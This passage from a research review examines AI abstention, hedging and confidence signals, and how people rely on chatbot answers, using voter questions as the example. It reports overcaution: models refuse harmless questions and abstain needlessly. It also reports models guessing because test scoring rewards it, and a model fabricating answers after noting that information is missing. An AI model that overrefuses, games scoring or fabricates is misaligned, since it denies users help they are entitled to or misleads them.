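Web search lets a chatbot look up a deadline, but it can also make the chatbot less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which doesn't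 specify the country or the US state. Abstention on these questions fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. A voter who asks for "the registration deadline" without naming a state also leaves out necessary context.

### Right once and right every time

A model that usually answers correctly can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When each question in a group was tried four times, their chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% right on a single try, but its chance of getting all 16 right was 63.0%.

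The pattern of errors matters for disclosure. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 2.2% of single tries wrong. If those errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors were therefore concentrated on a few questions, and it got nearly all of those wrong on every try. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries succeeded raised its accuracy only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

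Repeating a question would therefore expose few of this model's mistakes, unless its wrong answers differed from one another. Rewording the question may work better, because when one of the top 12 models failed on any question in a group of four, it usually failed on only one.

Kelly and colleagues also had an AI judge look for hedging in wrong answers. It found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the cases it read from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found them in 26%, 10% and 6%. Most wrong answers from each company came with no warning. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged on right answers, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic's hedges are the most informative.

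These figures apply only loosely to civic questions, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace some of this unwarranted confidence to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. Developers who use such scores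 to choose models and training methods will tend to favour models that guess.

The tests are only one cause of models' errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove, under simplified conditions, that models will make errors after their first stage of training even if the training text contains none. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A town clerk's opening hours may also appear on just one page, whereas state capitals appear on many. Later training is supposed to teach the model to admit such gaps, and the scoring of tests matters at that stage.

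*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, proposes a remedy. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). The same threshold applies to a voter who must either act on an answer or ignore it.

Suppose a careful model answers 60 of 100 questions, 54 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 40. A bold model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right.

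| Penalty for a wrong answer | Careful model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 64 |
| 1 | 48 | 28 |
| 3 | 36 | −44 |

Something similar happened on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Penalties for errors are an old idea. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists a measure that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point for each error. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test, scores wrong guesses below abstentions. The proposal in Nature adds that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to the stakes.

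Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers then added a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for the highest accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. The experiment shows which scoring rules favour cautious models, but it can't show whether new leaderboards would change how companies train them.

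### What training to abstain costs

Developers can also directly train models to abstain, but the models may then decline questions they could have answered. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, it earned a point for a right answer and lost one for saying "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, it earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing.

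| Version of the model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers answerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Trained on both, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained on both, with the penalty (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

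Liang and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first and last rows, in which needless abstention hardly rises. The second row is a better baseline for judging how many right answers are lost, because it covers a version of the model given similar training without unanswerable questions. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1's share of right answers to answerable questions is 10.3 points lower, and its share of wrong answers is 9.6 points lower (22.4% against 32.0%). On those questions alone, the exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good, which is probably true for registration deadlines.

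A model can abstain more reliably while losing far fewer correct answers. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, another small model, often noted in its reasoning that a question lacked essential information and then made up an answer anyway. The test questions were mathematics problems with missing facts and questions from AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of unanswerable questions. At first the model handled 47.0% of the unanswerable questions properly. A two-sentence instruction to abstain when necessary raised this to 74.8%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 90.6% to 90.3%. Brief training on a single unanswerable problem, without the instruction, raised the share handled properly to 86.1%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 87.1% and needless abstention rose from zero to 3.2%.

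Needless abstention also varies widely among existing models. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and 6% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained too rarely, on 11% of the questions where it should have.

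Some models also decline harmless questions because of safety rules, which is over-refusal in the strict sense. In *Humanity's First Exam*, only Anthropic's models did this. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries and Claude Fable 5.2 on 0.6%.

Much of this research uses questions that have no answer because a fact is missing or a premise is false. Virginia's registration deadline does have an answer, but a model may have learned an old one. A model could become very good at detecting missing information and still give an outdated date with full confidence.

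### How to count a hedge

A reply such as "I think it's October 23, but check" is partly an answer and partly a warning. Test designers have to decide how to classify such replies, and their decision can change which system looks better.

In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that answer questions from 245 Korean regional policy reports, which are close to civic information. Of the 100 questions, 90 had answers in the reports and 10 didn't. One system retrieved eight passages and wrote an answer from them, with instructions to say it couldn't confirm the answer if the passages didn't contain it. The other, MARO, used five AI agents to plan, search, select, write and check. The table shows the first of three runs. The researchers call abstentions "refusals".

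| | MARO | Simple system |
|---|---|---|
| **10 unanswerable questions** | 0 abstentions, 9 hedges, 1 answer | 10 abstentions |
| **90 answerable questions** | 0 abstentions, 1 hedge, 89 answers | 18 abstentions, 72 answers |

MARO's hedged replies stated that evidence was missing and then gave related information. Whether MARO outperforms the simple system depends on how these replies are classified. If hedges count as abstentions, MARO responded appropriately to 90% of the unanswerable questions and 99% of the answerable ones, an average of 94%. The simple system got 100% and 80%, an average of 90%. If the same hedges count as answers, MARO gets 0% and 100%, and its average falls to 50%, far below the simple system's.

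The rates are rough because there were only ten unanswerable questions. The researchers also sorted replies with a keyword rule, which agreed with human reviewers in 67 of 80 cases about whether a reply was a refusal. Still, the simple system's needless abstentions suggest that strict instructions can make a system too cautious. In 8 of the 18 cases, it had retrieved at least one relevant passage but still replied that it couldn't confirm the answer.

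Other researchers define abstention differently. Xie and colleagues follow AbstentionBench in counting a reply with caveats or partial information as abstention if it doesn't commit to an answer. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, treats a final answer that mixes an answer with an abstention as invalid. A model's abstention rate therefore means little unless the study explains how it counted hedged replies.

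### Training with a listener

The Brier reward can make a model's stated confidence accurate, but it doesn't measure how people respond to that confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) added a listener to the training. One model answered trivia questions, and a second, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. Training favoured replies that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

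When people were then tested with the trained model, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and accepted right ones about as often as before. The model had learned to hedge more when it was likely to be wrong, and to use an authoritative tone or add details when it was likely to be right. The same training could backfire on a recently changed voting rule, because a model that assigned high confidence to the old date would state it in the tone that people had learned to trust.

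## Experiments on answers that state their own confidence in words

Readers may use a chatbot's hedges to tell doubtful answers from sound ones, or they may trust the chatbot less overall. Either reaction can reduce overreliance, but only the first improves appropriate reliance. To distinguish the two reactions, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

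### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in AI answers to medical questions, in a setting much like a voter's. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers picked the questions so that half of these answers were wrong.

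In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gap |
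|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| First-person hedges on half | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 89% | 60% | 29 points |
| No AI answers | 78% | 35% | 43 points |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Neither type made participants as a whole less likely to accept the AI's right answers. The separate rates for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the overall results. People without AI got the most answers right, 74%, but the others used an AI that was wrong half the time.

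Comparing hedged with unhedged answers inside each group shows a cost.

| Type of hedge | Right answers accepted, unhedged | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, unhedged | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 93% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

First-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by about 4 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8. For impersonal hedges, the drops were 12 and 15 points. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers therefore widened a little in both groups. But d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, gives a different result when calculated from these rates. It is about 1.3 in the first-person group with or without the hedge, and in the impersonal group it falls from 1.2 to 0.9 with the hedge. On that measure, the individual hedges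 mostly made people less inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

Accuracy rose even though the hedges carried no information, most likely because they prompted people to check the answers. In this way, a random hedge can work like a static disclaimer that people act on. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also reported relying on the AI's answer less often when it was hedged (57% against 73%).

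First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them accepted only 56% of wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges had neither effect. Asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

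These results offer little support for the implied truth effect, at least for wrong answers. People who saw hedges on some answers accepted unhedged wrong ones no more often than people who saw no hedges.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

When an AI answer includes no statement of confidence, people have to judge it by how it reads, and they do this badly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the US, who each read 40 AI answers and estimated how likely each one was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions from across the range of each model's confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

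The study compares people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between people's expected calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's discrimination score and the model's, with a score of 50% being chance.

| Model and questions | Discrimination score of the model's internal confidence | Discrimination score of people's estimates | Discrimination gap |
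|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% | 16.2 points |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% | 18.9 points |

The token probabilities held useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. People's estimates were also much worse calibrated than the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the AI was right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting the AI's errors on it.

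In a second set of experiments, people trusted replies more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34, while some replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People's discrimination score was 54% for the long replies and 57% for the barest, with no sign of a real difference. A voter might likewise trust a paragraph about registration rules more than a bare date, even if both give the same wrong date. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on human preferences may encourage long replies, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

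The second set of experiments also varied the wording, so that each reply said the AI was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of the model's internal confidence. People's estimates followed the wording closely. The researchers then simulated an honest chatbot by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models.

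However, every participant saw a mix of matched and mismatched wording, so they couldn't learn to trust the chatbot's hedges. The benefit might be larger with a chatbot whose hedges had proved reliable.

Wording that matched the model's confidence made participants' beliefs more accurate, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. When they gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's 82% of the time. The study doesn't report that figure separately for right and wrong AI answers. When participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

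The participants had learned which answers to doubt, but they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. Kim and colleagues' participants could check answers by searching the web, and their accuracy rose even though the hedges were random.

### Better judgement or less trust

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) distinguishes baseline trust, which is how much people trust an AI overall, from confidence sensitivity, which is how strongly their trust varies with the confidence it states. People in the experiment adjusted both with repeated experience of the AI's confidence and accuracy. If a hedge only lowers baseline trust, people will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. If it works through confidence sensitivity, they will reject mainly the hedged answers, which helps only if those are more often wrong.

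The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes close to a direct test of the two explanations, because it compared the same hedges placed in two ways. The researchers put them on wrong moves in one condition and where the model was uncertain in the other. The AI's apparent confidence fell from 86 out of 100 without hedges to 59 in the first condition and 57 in the second. If reduced trust explained the benefit, both placements should have helped about equally, but only the researchers' placement on wrong moves helped.

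Looking at individual moves shows why the model's own hedges failed.

| Type of move | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the model hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, but the model hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but the model didn't hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, and the model didn't hedge | 69% | 72% |

The hedges reduced acceptance of right moves far more than acceptance of wrong ones. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves also rose slightly, as the implied truth effect would predict. These breakdowns are rough, since only 13 of the hedged moves were right and the fall in acceptance of hedged wrong moves could be due to chance.

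The 38-point loss on right moves is much bigger than the 4 to 12 points in the medical experiment. One probable reason is that people in the medical experiment could look up a hedged answer and find that it was right. People in the puzzle experiment couldn't see the board and had only the AI's description of the piece it had chosen, so a misplaced hedge was harder to overrule.

General wariness did play some part even when the hedges were well placed. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%, and acceptance of right moves also fell slightly. The larger benefit still came from putting hedges on errors. (Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' experiment as one in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. In fact, Kim and colleagues found a clear improvement with first-person hedges.)

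A hedge can also raise trust. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) used the word-guessing game Codenames and found that medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate. If a moderate hedge makes an AI seem more trustworthy even when it performs badly, a company could use such hedges to gain users' trust without helping them find errors.

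Other signals affect how people feel about their answers more than how well they choose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions and reported similar reliance on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty about a whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors.

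### How people read "likely"

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead readers if they take it to mean more or less confidence than the model has. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier research on the probabilities people attach to phrases like these. On average, people take "very likely" to mean about 85%, "quite likely" 72% and "somewhat likely" 59%.

People's readings of these words vary widely around the averages. In Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 research, one of the pooled sources, the middle half of readings of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. In the earlier example, where voters can't check the answer and the threshold for acting is 80%, a voter who reads "likely" as 85% should act on the answer, but one who reads it as 55% should ignore it.

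The word "possible" is even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people use and interpret it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. A voter might therefore read "probably" as a higher probability in a reply about whether polling places open on time than in one about whether officials will reject a ballot.

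According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people's readings of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" overlap enough for medicine and intelligence agencies to base standard scales on them. The inclusion of "possible" suggests that the threshold for agreement is fairly loose. A chatbot could use a few fixed phrases and state the probability each one represents, which would at least stop it from using ten phrases for the same level of doubt.

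First-person phrases such as "fairly sure" have the same problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted "somewhat sure" answers more than "not sure" ones and less than "sure" ones. Readers can use that order to decide which answers to check first, but a voter who needs an answer that is at least 80% likely to be correct can't tell whether "somewhat sure" meets that threshold.

Readers may also miss a mild hedge. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, people rated replies as confident whether the wording was confident or tentative. One tentative reply described a symptom as "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The replies dealt with different symptoms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, a single "probably" may not be enough to warn a voter who is about to miss a deadline.

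### The same phrase in different languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured the effect of strong wording on reliance in English, French, German and Japanese. They first had models answer multiple-choice questions and include a phrase that expressed confidence or doubt. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure").

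The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages.

The overreliance risk combines the two parts:

Overreliance risk = share of strongly worded replies that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

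For GPT-4o, the results were as follows.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that are wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

For every 100 strongly worded answers in Japanese, the researchers estimate that people would rely on about 12 wrong ones, compared with 7 or 8 in English. The two percentages behind this estimate come from different questions. Participants never saw the answers, so the experiment can't provide separate reliance rates for right and wrong ones. The calculation assumes that people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

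The measure also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. Multiplying the measure by those shares gives about 3 wrong answers relied on per 100 answers of any kind in English and about 5 in German. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, so at most 41% were strong, which puts the figure below 5 per 100.

Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" to avoid sounding too assertive, so these phrases are weaker evidence of doubt than they are in English. The same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. A chatbot that translated an English hedge word for word could therefore give a Japanese-speaking voter less of a warning. In French and German, people responded to weak and moderate wording much as they did in English.

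People also tended to rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones. Cutting phrases like "I'm certain" would not eliminate overreliance, because readers treat an answer that states no confidence level as a confident one.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages rated how confident an AI seemed in 80 answers per language. They gave a lower and an upper bound for each answer. In English, these averaged 39% and 61%, so even a single reader tends to interpret a hedge as a range more than 20 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others for the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most confident ones.

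The apparent conflict between that last result and the heavy reliance on strong wording in Japanese may arise because Terranova and colleagues asked how confident the AI seemed, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on it. People can rely on an AI without thinking it sounds certain. Terranova and colleagues also used different phrases in different languages and had only 7 to 10 people rate each language. Rathi and colleagues tested the same people in two languages, which is better evidence that the language itself changes the response.

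### Older models and other subjects

The medical experiment used AI answers from 2023, and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Rathi and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are generally more accurate, so there are fewer wrong answers that hedges could stop people from trusting and more right answers that hedges could lead them to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and people respond to each hedge as they did in the medical experiment.

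| Hedging policy | Type of hedge | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Fewer right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge on all 1,000 answers | First-person | 8 | 33 |
| Hedge on all 1,000 answers | Impersonal | 15 | 105 |
| Hedge on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong | First-person | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Hedge on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong | Impersonal | 9 | 5 |

Hedging every answer helps people avoid more errors but also leads them to disregard many more correct answers. People might respond more strongly to a hedge they rarely see, or ignore one that appears on every answer, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the trade-off.

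None of these experiments tested questions about voting. The exam questions that Rathi and colleagues used leave out the sections on US government and politics, US history and US foreign policy. The medical questions are the closest match to questions about a registration deadline, because few people know the answer and a search can find it. They are a poorer guide to claims about politicians, where readers may have a firm opinion before they see the hedge.

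## Experiments on confidence labels, highlighting, disclaimers and sources

A chatbot can express uncertainty in the wording of an answer, or its designers can show it separately as a label, a percentage, highlighting or a standing disclaimer. They can also add links so readers can check the answer. Labels are easier to standardise than wording, but people still have to interpret them correctly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI and an experiment with 5,151 to study how people interpret such labels.

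### What people think "confidence" means

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence shown in several formats. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence measured. If a chatbot gave a registration deadline and marked it "85% confident", they might take that to mean any of the following:

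- The date has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the reply is accurate.
- 85% of the reply comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the date.

Only the first meaning matches calibration. Under the third, a reply that accurately copied an outdated web page would warrant 100%. The fourth could do the most harm, because it gives people a reason not to check. One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings within one interview.

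Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because they seemed more exact, though some objected that they couldn't tell how a percentage was calculated. But in the experiment, people trusted replies with percentages less than replies with any other signal. The differences were small, and the percentage used for low confidence was 30%, which may sound worse than "low confidence".

### Labels that carry no information

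Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as the advice to water the snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned independently of whether the answer was right.

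People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the arbitrary labels affected ratings as much as actual correctness did. The labels had about the same effect on correct and incorrect answers, so people rated incorrect answers labeled high confidence about as accurate as correct answers labeled low confidence.

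The labels carried no information, so the experiment shows how people react to labels but not what calibrated ones would achieve. If the two effects simply add up, we can roughly estimate from the ratings that putting "high" on every right answer and "low" on every wrong one would have doubled the gap between them, from about 0.15 points to 0.30. People might respond more strongly to labels that had proved reliable over time, but each participant saw only one answer. Participants also rated a static screenshot, with nothing to click and no decision to make, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of reliance.

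After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, trust depended mostly on that, and the type of signal made no detectable difference. Trust dropped furthest when an answer with a high-confidence label turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious labels may be preferable. Such labels would help protect a chatbot's reputation, but they would also make people less likely to accept some right answers.

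The effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics. The data therefore don't clearly support the researchers' suggestion that confidence signals work less well on medical questions, which would be a concern for other high-stakes topics such as voting.

### Why lower overreliance often came with lower useful reliance

Bo and colleagues measured separately how often people followed helpful and harmful advice. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and the other three saw one of these versions:

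- **Disclaimer:** the plain advice, followed by a fixed reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting:** the plain advice, with red or pink over words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the jar task, people count as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards the AI's number.

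| Version | Logic: followed helpful advice | Logic: followed harmful advice | Gap | Jar: followed helpful advice | Jar: followed harmful advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

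On the logic questions, highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points but also reduced useful reliance by 14. On the jar task, the implicit answer reduced overreliance by 16 points and useful reliance by 35, so people followed good and bad advice equally often.

The likely explanation is that these designs made advice seem more doubtful, or harder to use, without showing which advice was wrong. The disclaimer was the same every time. The implicit answer left people to do the last step of the calculation themselves, whether or not the advice was good, and many seem to have ignored the advice instead. Highlighting varied with token probability, but a low probability can reflect doubt about the wording rather than the fact. The researchers also asked people not to consult outside sources, so those who doubted the advice could rely only on their own judgement.

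The disclaimer did better on the logic questions, where it widened the gap from 10 points to 27. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which contained all the information needed to solve it. But the evidence is thin. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons between the different versions and plain advice on their appropriate reliance ratio, and only this one reached statistical significance (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests). On the jar task, the disclaimer made almost no difference to the gap. The session took about ten minutes, and people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

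For a registration deadline, a disclaimer would instead have to get voters to look at the state's website, which this experiment ruled out.

The disclaimer also took little extra time to read. People spent longer on highlighted advice and longest on the implicit answer, but the extra time didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Highlighting also made people rate the AI as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, people's confidence in their answers rose more when they were wrong to follow or ignore the advice than when they were right to. Feeling surer after reading a chatbot's answer is therefore not a good reason for a voter to skip checking it.

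### Highlighting in answers about public policy

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used policy questions, which are closer to civic information. They showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI search answers to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime, whether immigration takes jobs and how governments fight inflation. Each group saw the same text with different additions and rated it on a seven-point trust scale that combined accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and lack of bias.

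The highlighting in this experiment reflected outside evidence instead of the model's own probabilities. The researchers highlighted claims in orange if they conflicted with evidence found online and in green if they had valid references. Each person saw both colours on some answers and only orange on others. Overall, highlighting reduced trust by 0.16 points compared with plain answers, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours.

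Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust even when it also marks well-supported claims. But if people saw the two versions about equally often, the paper's figures imply that orange alone reduced trust by about a third of a point, while the two colours together hardly reduced it. Showing which claims are well supported might therefore limit the damage to useful information. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people accepted right claims and rejected wrong ones.

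The pattern across topics also leaves it unclear whether highlighting made people more discerning. Highlighting reduced trust in the answers about inflation and vaccines, which the researchers knew contained errors, but it also reduced trust in the answers about climate change, tax and healthcare.

People spent about five seconds less on each page with highlighting than on a plain one. One reason may be that the highlighted answers had no links, so someone who noticed a claim highlighted in orange had nothing to open.

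Another group first read a general introduction to Google's AI search that described its safeguards and its limitations, such as misidentified facts. Reading it had no detectable effect on trust. The text was more favourable than a typical disclaimer, but the result is a further reason to doubt that a general warning will change how people judge a particular answer.

### Uncertainty about the whole answer, its steps or its words

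A reply about voting may contain a correct deadline and a wrong rule about identification, so a single percentage can hide the part that needs checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested whether more detail helps. The researchers gave 192 Americans, all with degrees, eight hard medical questions and AI answers, half of them wrong. Everyone could open links or search the web. Three groups also saw the model's uncertainty in one of these forms:

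- a percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage on each
- shading on each word, based on token probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 31 points | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 62% |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 65% |
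| Words | 89% | 57% | 31 points | 65% |

No display made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Word-level shading made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas Bo and colleagues' highlighting made them accept fewer of both on the logic questions. Perhaps the unshaded words looked verified, as the implied truth effect would predict, but the study didn't test this.

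People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked answers less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers see this as a shift from independent checking to relying on the AI.

People who saw the diagram did aim their searches well, however. They searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Their search rate on wrong answers was about the same as the overall rate in the group without a display, so they cut back mainly on right answers, as they should with a good signal. Their final answers didn't improve, though, because they still accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers.

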